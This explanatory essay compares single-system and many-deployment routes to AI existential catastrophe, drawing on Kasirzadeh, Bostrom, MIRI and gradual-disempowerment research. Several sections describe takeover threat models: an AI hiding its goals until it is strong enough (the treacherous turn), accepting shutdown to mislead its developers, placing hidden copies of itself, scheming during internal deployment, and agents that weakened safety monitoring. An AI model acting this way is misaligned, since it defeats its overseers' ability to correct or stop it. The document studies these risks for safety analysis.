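# Whether an AI catastrophe would come from one powerful system or from many ordinary deployments

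## The two routes and how they differ

Researchers who think AI could destroy or permanently cripple human civilization disagree about how it would happen. Some expect one very capable AI system, or one group controlling such a system, to be enough. Others expect harm to build up across many ordinary uses of AI in banks, newsrooms, ministries and armies, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone. The first is the decisive route and the second is the accumulative route.

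Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two routes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. The paper criticizes the habit of separating existential risks, such as extinction caused by a superintelligent machine, from social or ethical risks, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak about existential risk, made this separation when he told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If the accumulative route is real, the two kinds of risk can't be kept separate, because enough social and ethical harms could together cause an existential catastrophe.

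### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its own future. The most cited definition, according to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and includes both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. Toby Ord described three forms such a catastrophe could take in a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*. Humanity could die out, survive in "a world in ruins" where civilization has collapsed and can never be rebuilt, or live in "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely.

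Existential catastrophes differ from other terrible events in being permanent. A war that killed billions of people would not qualify if the survivors could recover. The permanence doesn't have to be certain, though. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling, and would still count its arrival as an existential catastrophe because it would remove nearly all the probability of a good future.

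No disaster has to occur at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this explicit by splitting the probability in two. Write E for any existential outcome, and C for a disaster on the scale of civilization that AI helps to cause. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to preserve or recover what it needs. The second covers futures without such a disaster in which people, who may be healthy and prosperous, permanently lose their say over where civilization is going. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dropping the second term means assuming its probability is zero. When the loss happens slowly, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, it is called gradual disempowerment. The accumulative route can therefore fall under either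 term, since it can end in a collapse or in a gradual loss of human control.

### Deployment, takeoff and strategic advantage

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether or not the public has access to it. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the company that developed it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future systems will be deployed internally first.

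On the decisive route, a catastrophe could happen before a model is released. If one system is enough to cause it, that system may be enough while it is still running on its developer's own computers. The accumulative route depends much more on wide use. Car makers crash-test a car before they sell it because the main danger is to the customer, and many AI companies' safety policies follow the same pattern by testing a model before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, objects to this approach.

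Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months, and a slow one takes years. Takeoff speed affects how far one developer can get ahead before the others catch up. A lead large enough to overcome all opposition is called a decisive strategic advantage. The outcome is unipolar if one actor or AI system dominates, and multipolar if several hold comparable power.

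### The two hypotheses

In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, causes "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until an event that a more resilient society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

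The two routes differ in where the disturbance starts, how it spreads and how the catastrophe develops. A decisive catastrophe starts from one superintelligence. Its effects reach every important part of society and run in one direction, since each gain in resources or influence makes the next easier and nothing counteracts the trend. An accumulative catastrophe starts in many places, as different AI systems each cause a local disturbance. These disturbances spread along particular channels, such as from automated trading into credit or from surveillance into politics, and grow as they meet. Kasirzadeh draws the path to catastrophe as a zigzag, with partial recoveries even as underlying fragility increases.

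Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), gives a familiar example of each route. Nuclear war is the decisive example, because a few people have central control of the weapons and could deliberately start a chain of events that ends in extinction. A financial crisis is the accumulative example, because no single powerful bank causes it. Instead, a network of connected banks gradually becomes less resilient, nobody corrects the problem, and then some event triggers the crisis.

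The same technology can serve as an example of both routes. Kasirzadeh also uses nuclear weapons, but as an example of accumulation, because every addition to the stockpiles slightly raises the risk of war. In an arms race, only the probability of disaster accumulates, and cities are undamaged until war begins, whereas a banking system heading for a crisis is itself getting weaker.

AI could cause a catastrophe by either the decisive or the accumulative route. Vredenburgh observes that each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add a little to the total probability of a decisive catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 new systems had an independent 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This is still the decisive route, even though the risk builds up over many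 systems, because one system is enough to cause the catastrophe. The accumulative route requires the harms themselves to combine, which is a stronger claim than that the risks add up.

The accumulative route can fit even some definitions of catastrophe that seem to exclude it. In a passage from 2020 that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, and adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. Taken strictly, this would exclude a long decline. But a decline may have a point of no return, and that point can be the decisive moment even if its causes took decades and nobody noticed it passing.

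One definition that Greaves considers but does not favor requires no decisive moment. It compares the expected value of humanity's future (the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each is) at two dates, and counts an existential catastrophe between them if a large fraction of that value has been lost. Greaves suggests 90% for "a large fraction" and would accept 50%. At 50%, a society that lost 2% of its remaining prospects every year would have undergone an existential catastrophe after 35 years, even if no single year was decisive. Ord's wording therefore settles only what the term covers, and whether gradual harm could actually cause such a large loss remains an empirical question.

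### Number, speed and intention

A route is decisive if one system, or one group controlling it, is enough to cause the catastrophe, however long it takes and whether or not anyone intends it. Arguments about the two routes often confuse the number of AI systems involved with how quickly the harm arrives and whether it is intended. The standard descriptions encourage this confusion. Kasirzadeh makes suddenness part of the decisive hypothesis, and Vredenburgh attributes decisive risks to agents who act intentionally from a position of central control.

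In the cases below, the three vary separately. Most of the cases come from *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), which collects scenarios from other researchers. The dictatorship is adapted from Greaves and the attack on power grids from Kasirzadeh.

| Case | How many systems | How the harm arrives | Does any person intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI becomes superintelligent almost at once and takes control | One | Suddenly | No |
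| One AI among many pulls ahead by degrees until nothing can oppose it | One | Slowly | No |
| A ruling group uses AI to make its dictatorship permanent | One, in one group's hands | Either way | Yes |
| Several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide up the economy | Several | Quickly | No |
| AIs with slightly wrong goals take over more and more of society's work | Many | Slowly, with no clear turning point | No |
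| AI erodes trust, markets and security for years, then an attack on power grids brings collapse | Many | Slowly, then suddenly | The attack, yes; most of the erosion, no |

Someone who saw only the last week of the power-grid case would take it for a decisive catastrophe, and the early years of the AI that gradually pulls ahead might look like ordinary commercial competition. The speed of harm is also distinct from the speed of takeoff, because people can still lose control within days after AI abilities have grown steadily for years.

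The case of several superintelligences dividing up the economy fits neither route well. Perhaps none of them could have overcome humanity alone, but they are too powerful to count as ordinary deployments. It is even harder to count systems when thousands of copies of one model are running, because the copies behave much like one system if they pursue a shared goal, but not if they merely share a flaw.

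Malice is a poor guide to either route. An AI that disables its operators so that it can finish a task does so on purpose, in the sense that the act is a step in its plan, but it need not bear them any ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dangerous behavior can come from a badly specified objective, from training that generalizes in unexpected ways, or from the incentives of the institution running the system, without any hostile machine. On the accumulative route, propaganda and cyberattacks are deliberate, but a company that automates its customer service is usually just trying to save money.

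Specialists had not settled on one route when Clarke and Martin were writing. In a survey, researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible explanations. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to a gradual loss of control to many AIs with slightly wrong goals, and 16% to a related scenario in which many widely deployed AIs turn out to have quite different goals and take control, typically during a crisis. They gave 26% to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter to other causes. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its categories match the two routes only loosely, since a war could belong to either.

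### Why the distinction matters for policy

The number of systems largely determines whom a government has to watch. If one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the natural response is frontier regulation, or rules for the few developers of the most capable models. Kasirzadeh compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced development and a coordinated plan for emergencies. If harm builds up across many deployments, rules for a handful of companies will miss much of it. Governments then need deployment monitoring, which tracks the effects of AI in use across sectors and users, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The speed of a catastrophe affects how long anyone has to respond, and whether someone intends it affects whether the threat of punishment would help. Kasirzadeh wants to combine both kinds of oversight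 in one tiered arrangement. A government with a limited budget and few experts must still decide how much to spend on each, so it needs a view on which route is more likely.

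## The case that one powerful system is enough

The argument that one powerful system is enough to cause a catastrophe took its modern form in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are far more confident than most researchers. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

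In this argument, developers build a system that is far more capable than the people overseeing it and whose goals conflict with human interests. The system hides the conflict until people can no longer stop it. It then gains a decisive strategic advantage, and humanity gets no second attempt. The conclusion depends on every step, so refuting any one of them would defeat the argument.

### A system far more capable than its overseers

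MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and within about a year it was beating the strongest in every match. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, surpassed every human player after three days of training that used no human games.

Computers are also fast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, offers a rough calculation. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a digital mind could think

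1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times faster than a person. At that speed, one week of running time gives about 190 years of thought. The figure describes what present hardware would physically permit, and no existing model works this way. Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes a more modest assumption. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, each copy would get through about two years of thinking in a week.

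*AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. This would be a catastrophe from one powerful system only if the AI's copies shared a goal.

### Why its goals would conflict with human interests

In this argument, MIRI counts a system as having a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, since it keeps finding new ways to win whatever its opponent does.

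Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is true, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it. But the thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, only that they are possible.

MIRI's argument depends partly on a claim about training. Developers adjust a large network until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it directly. MIRI expects the resulting goals to resemble the intended ones only under the conditions of training, and compares this to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

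The second part of Bostrom's argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, which Kasirzadeh retells, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh also gives an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

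It is not settled how far instrumental convergence applies to real systems. Sienicki and Sienicki point to mathematical work showing that, in some models of decision-making, the best strategies tend to keep options open or gain power, but that work doesn't show that a trained network will follow the best strategy. The argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead and pursues an open-ended goal without limit, and weaker for one that does a bounded task and stops.

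### Concealment and the decisive advantage

An AI with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak. The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when this stops being true. In the story he uses to introduce it, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, and they let it out because it behaves better as its intelligence rises. Their evidence is accurate, but it all comes from systems too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

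The turn doesn't have to be planned from the beginning. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years it does so by being useful and pleasant, and it has nothing to hide until it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom also describes an AI that lets its programmers shut it down after a reassuring malfunction, because they will draw the wrong lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

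How much an evaluator can learn from an AI's good behavior depends on how well a deceptive AI would hide its goal. Suppose the evaluator thinks an AI is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding a dangerous goal. If a deceptive AI would pass every test, passing leaves the odds of safety at 1 to 1. If it would slip up in one test out of five, ten independent passes raise those odds to about 9 to 1, because 1 ÷ 0.8^10 is about 9.3.

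MIRI accepts that the first systems to try deception are bad at it. It cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model kept instructions secret throughout its evaluations and reasoned clumsily about when to lie. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can keep a secret, but not that it would develop a dangerous one on its own.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) summarizes Bostrom's claim as the first mover thesis, which holds that the first superintelligence could, by being first, gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence and form a "singleton", a single power able to shape the whole future. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how an AI might get there. It avoids suspicion, places copies of itself where nobody will look, and builds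 its own supply chains, at first through hired people who each do one harmless-looking task. It has an incentive to hide all of this until the last stage, when it removes humanity's ability to interfere or to build a competitor.

Without this step, the other premises don't favor either route. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defends an argument with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper deliberately leaves open how the destruction happens, and mentions gradual economic disempowerment as one possibility. Someone could accept both premises and still expect the harm to come from many systems.

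### No second attempt

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the book's supplement, argues that engineers can't learn from failures here as they normally do. All safe testing happens before an AI is able to kill everyone, but what matters is how it behaves once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw Bob out, so the trial is weak evidence. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but that would test only AIs that can be fooled.

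*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critical essay about the book, replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, since developers have repeatedly observed failures and corrected them. A commenter on the essay partly agrees, because an AI that expects stronger rivals later might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success, and its failure would be a warning. But the commenter thinks an AI that was 95% confident of success would present a new situation.

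The commenter is right that some system would be the first to have a good chance of causing a catastrophe. But the lessons of earlier tests would apply better to that system if it were only slightly more capable than the last one tested. The argument that there would be no second attempt therefore depends on how much more capable each system is than the last.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or governments could ban it. If powerful systems arrive, their goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure rates, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed. If every rate is 50%, the result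 is about 6%. To get below 1%, the average rate has to be under about 32%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can be fairly optimistic about each protection and still be left with a serious risk.

### When people hold the power

One system could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what it is told. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize a state. In the past, such a group needed soldiers and officials to follow its orders, and it could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI that can do their work removes the need for their cooperation.

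Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three scenarios. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems later used across the government and the armed forces, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI that excels at cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy, while everyone else uses something weaker.

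If a group used an AI to seize power in one state, the AI would need no goals of its own, and it would have to outwit only the people defending that state's institutions, not all of humanity. This scenario is easier to believe than the one about an independent superintelligence because it drops the most disputed premises. But it is also further from an existential catastrophe, since coups and dictatorships have been common and none has yet ended humanity's prospects. To cause such a catastrophe, the group would have to keep power permanently and either extend it to other countries or stop them from reversing it. AI might help the group keep power, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from mutiny.

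### Why public release is not required

A dangerous system could do its damage while working only for the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a company that automates its research with a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The AI could gain influence without breaking out, because its job would already give it computing power and a role in designing its successors, and perhaps in the safety research meant to catch it.

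Companies also give their internal systems more freedom than their products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could point it at a harmful goal, either on purpose or through a badly written instruction. Customers, journalists and competitors, who regularly find problems in public products, would see none of this.

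Commercial incentives also favor keeping the most powerful systems inside one company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that the leading company will use its best models to speed up its own research, which would extend its lead, and will become less willing to share them. Still, an AI inside a developer starts with control over software, not factories or armies. To cause a catastrophe, it would need a way to affect the outside world, such as a network connection, employees who act on its advice, or later models that customers use.

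### What one system would need

Sienicki and Sienicki name five properties that would let an AI have civilization-scale effects on its own, and add a sixth factor, the weakness of the safeguards around it. The table compares each of the six with what existing systems can do.

| Condition | What it means | What existing systems show | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Skill at the tasks involved | Expert mathematics and programming | Inventing and building technology that defeats every defender |
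| Autonomy | Choosing and taking steps without approval | Agents complete many long software tasks alone | Running a hostile project for months |
| Access | Channels for affecting the world | Code, servers and training runs inside companies | Command of laboratories, factories or weapons |
| Persistence | Continuing across time and interruptions | Memory and services that run continuously | Surviving a determined attempt at shutdown |
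| Strategic skill | Anticipating opponents and adapting | Clumsy deception in tests | Outmaneuvering governments |
| Weak safeguards | Failures of testing, monitoring and intervention | Looser restrictions on internal models | All important safeguards failing for long enough |

The evidence is strongest for capability and autonomy. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI generates about 90% of the code written inside Anthropic. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. Concealment and takeover depend most on strategic skill against people who are fighting back, and there is much less evidence about that skill.

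Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the properties as a checklist. An AI that lacked persistence could still cause lasting effects with one brief action, and an AI with little autonomy could help a harmful user. In a coup, people would supply the access and much of the strategy, so the AI would need less access and strategic ability of its own. An AI acting alone would have to obtain everything itself, and there is no evidence yet that any one system has all of these properties at the level required.

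### Intelligence is not the same as power

The case that one powerful system is enough depends heavily on whether intelligence would give that system power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a premise from Bostrom's book that an early superintelligence would have both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. Sienicki and Sienicki object that cognitive ability doesn't automatically bring physical, economic or political power. An AI needs a channel through which to act, and the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

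Yudkowsky and Soares respond that groups with fairly small advantages in technology and planning have repeatedly dominated others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. MIRI compares a conflict with superintelligence to a modern army fighting one from the 11th century.

The conquistadors are an imperfect example, because they had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of their opponents. Their advantages in knowledge and weapons mattered a great deal, but worked through other people. An AI could also find allies, by paying or persuading them, and companies are already connecting AI to important systems because that makes it more useful. The objection therefore shows that access is a separate condition and that limiting it may help, but this is much less reassuring if developers grant access for commercial reasons.

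### Rivals would hold comparable systems

If several companies or countries have similar AI, each could use its own system to stop the others from taking over. Bostrom replies that one with a large enough lead would take over before its rivals caught up, and that even a slow takeoff could end with one winner.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a balance between superintelligences wouldn't protect people. Once several had agreed to divide the world's resources, they would have the same reason as a single one to keep newcomers out, including any new AI humans might build. A scheme for the AIs to police each other would also have to work on the first try.

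This may be a good reason to fear superintelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that one system is enough, because several systems would share control and perhaps none could have taken it alone. Comparable rivals are also an obstacle to a coup, since a small group with an ordinary AI has no special advantage over the state's defenders. The decisive route requires a lead over rivals, and whether anyone could get one needs a separate argument.

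### Physical bottlenecks slow any plan

Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow or concrete set faster. MIRI concedes that a civilization thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the same limit.

Time spent waiting for physical processes limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in about 13 months, and one that thinks 10,000 times as fast would need a year and a few hours. Nearly all the remaining time is waiting, so extra intelligence helps only if the AI can use it to shorten the wait.

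MIRI expects that a superintelligence would find ways to shorten the physical testing that new technology requires. Designers of space probes can't run many real tests, so they plan carefully and simulate, and a fast mind could do the same for every project. It could also choose very small machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested faster. Nobody knows how much this would shorten a real project. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is estimating how long a superintelligence would need to develop a particular technology, or with what resources. Until somebody does, claims that a takeover would need only weeks are guesses. Delay doesn't rule out a takeover by one system. It gives people more time to notice and respond, but that helps only if the AI fails to hide what it is doing.

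### The gap between capability and reliability

Current AI systems can do impressive things and still fail at ordinary tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a strong result on a reasoning test doesn't show that a system can plan, use tools and complete a task reliably. A takeover would be a very long task. If it had 50 essential steps and the AI got each one right 90% of the time, the plan would work about once in 200 attempts.

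The calculation assumes that one mistake is fatal. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one of them to work. An AI can also check its plans and start again, and mistakes made in private do little to set it back. But a failed cyberattack or a discovered copy may alert people who could stop the rest of its efforts. An AI's unreliability therefore protects people most at the steps they can see, and only if they react.

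Agents' mistakes on long plans offer some protection, but that protection is shrinking. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99.9%, a 50-step plan works about 95% of the time. Developers are trying to make this kind of improvement because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. An agent also doesn't have to be reliable to get around a safeguard. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

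## The case that harm builds up across many deployments

The combined effects of many ordinary AI products could cause a catastrophe even if each product mostly does what its customers want and none deceives its developers, escapes from a company or outmaneuvers a government. There are two quite different accounts of how those effects could build up to an existential catastrophe.

Harm from many AI deployments could build up to a catastrophe in two ways. In the first, a weakened society collapses after a shock that it could once have survived. In the second, called gradual disempowerment, people lose control over time. Nothing has to collapse, and people may even get richer as this happens.

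Harm that weakens resilience until a critical event is easy to confuse with harm that builds up without any shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as the first kind, but illustrates it with a flowchart in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities, which is a slow loss of income with no shock. The warning signs would also differ. Banks and power grids should be getting more fragile in the first case, but could become more reliable every year in the second.

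### From small disturbances to a tipping point

Kasirzadeh bases the first account on systems analysis, a method for studying how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Researchers have used it to trace financial shocks and to look for tipping points in the climate. Kasirzadeh uses it to describe a four-stage path for AI.

The path starts with local disturbances that may be minor, such as a bug in one AI model that makes other software fail, or a company automating a department and laying off its staff.

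The disturbances then spread through connected systems. A trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and the failure of one power station can overload others on the same grid. AI adds more connections. For example, if several companies train their models on the same corrupted data, the same errors can appear in all of those models.

Disturbances then compound, meaning they grow and make one another worse. One system may build on another's mistake and enlarge it. The effect can also return to its source, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with even more surveillance.

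The last stage is a tipping point, where a small additional push abruptly changes the whole system. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass shattering under increasing pressure. A simple calculation shows how gradual change can lead to such a point. Suppose every failure causes, on average, g further failures, and each of those causes g more. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

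failures, provided that g is below 1. At g = 0.5 the total is 2, and at g = 0.9 it is 10. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure to the average crisis, which few people would notice. A rise of the same size from 0.9 removes the limit altogether.

Nobody has measured anything like g for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds are. The argument shows that society could collapse if failures spread faster than people can repair them, but not that AI will bring society to that point.

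### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI agents manage much of industry and domestic life, and mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. The name comes from five kinds of harm that have been growing for years. The details, including the figures, are not forecasts.

| Letters | Kind of harm | The situation in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
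| M | Manipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to their reactions |
| I | Insecurity | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and forged messages look genuine |
| S, T | Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves |
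| E | Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth |
| R | Rights infringement | Constant data collection has eroded privacy, and automated profiling exposes people to unjustified scrutiny |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. Years of propaganda and fake videos have left people too divided to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Every government is busy with its own crisis, so they don't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

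The scenario is most convincing where an earlier harm removes a specific means of recovering from a later one. People normally get through a blackout because they trust official instructions, can still pay for things, and can get help from elsewhere. By 2040 in the scenario, manipulation has damaged that trust and automated trading has made markets fragile. The world economy has also split into rival American and Chinese blocs, which makes help less likely.

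### Whether the attack alone would have been enough

In Kasirzadeh's general account, a modest disturbance can bring down a society that has become fragile enough. But the disturbance in the scenario is a devastating, coordinated attack on three continents, which looks more like a decisive catastrophe after a long build-up. If one group planned the attack, it also comes close to what Vredenburgh describes as a decisive risk.

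One way to decide whether a catastrophe is accumulative is to ask whether the same attack would have caused one in a healthy society. As an invented example, suppose a healthy society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and years of erosion reduce this limit to 40. A shock of 60 is then catastrophic only because of the erosion, so the catastrophe is accumulative. A shock of 120 would have been catastrophic even without the erosion.

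Kasirzadeh clearly intends the first case. The blackouts lead to collapse because markets and trust are already weak, and the attack grows out of years of worsening cyberattacks. But nothing in the scenario suggests that a healthy society would recover from losing power on three continents. A smaller trigger, such as a software fault that cut off one region for a week, would be a clearer example.

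The argument is also stronger because smaller shocks happen more often than large ones. If shocks above 100 come once in 1,000 years and shocks above 40 come once in 50 years, then erosion that lowers the threshold for catastrophe from 100 to 40 makes a catastrophe 20 times as likely in any given year.

### Whether survivors could recover

No past collapse of a civilization ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that earlier civilizations were far less connected and that a collapse today could spread as the effects of COVID-19 did. The pandemic started in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

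This explains well why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The connected world also developed vaccines for COVID-19 within a year and reopened its economies. After a much worse disaster, survivors would still have books, tools and farmland. The collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if something stopped them from rebuilding, such as the engineered pathogens that Kasirzadeh mentions or a regime that nobody could remove.

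The second account explains more directly why the harm could be permanent. People recovered from earlier disasters and outlasted earlier tyrannies partly because every society needed them, and AI could end that need.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument about the economy, the state and culture on states' dependence on people. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they have always needed people to grow food, fight and carry out orders, and a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down.

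People control these institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more and is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to workers. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages of their own to spend. This works even if none of them care about each other's welfare.

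Governments need taxes, workers, soldiers and much voluntary compliance. The need for educated workers and motivated troops gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. States that depend less on their people tend to be less accountable to them. Rulers of countries that live on oil revenue or similar income, which political scientists call "rentier states", can use that income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

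Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and customs could spread only through human minds. Many harmful ones have spread widely, but a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. In all three areas, the need for people limited how badly things could go, and for how long.

### How AI could remove the need for people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well, and companies would have strong reasons to let it. A firm that insists on human review may lose business to a faster rival. Copying an AI takes only computing power, while training a person takes years, and employers must follow labor laws and pay payroll taxes for people but not for software. Once workers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, and their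 employers have less reason to teach it.

People could be losing influence even while the economic news was good. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the work of two economists, wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every job. After that, people might still live well on investments or public payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford to live.

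In government, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated police and soldiers would have no conscience to make them refuse an order. AI could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes elections that continue as before, but the winners merely approve what AI systems recommend. It also suggests that the two accounts are linked, because repeated emergencies draw governments' attention away from slower losses.

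In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and provide many of their friends and advisers. Ideas could then persist without people holding them. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

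People's own culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but who have little cultural influence over the states they live in.

### Why losses in one area weaken the others

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but businesses can use their influence to weaken both checks at the public's expense. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

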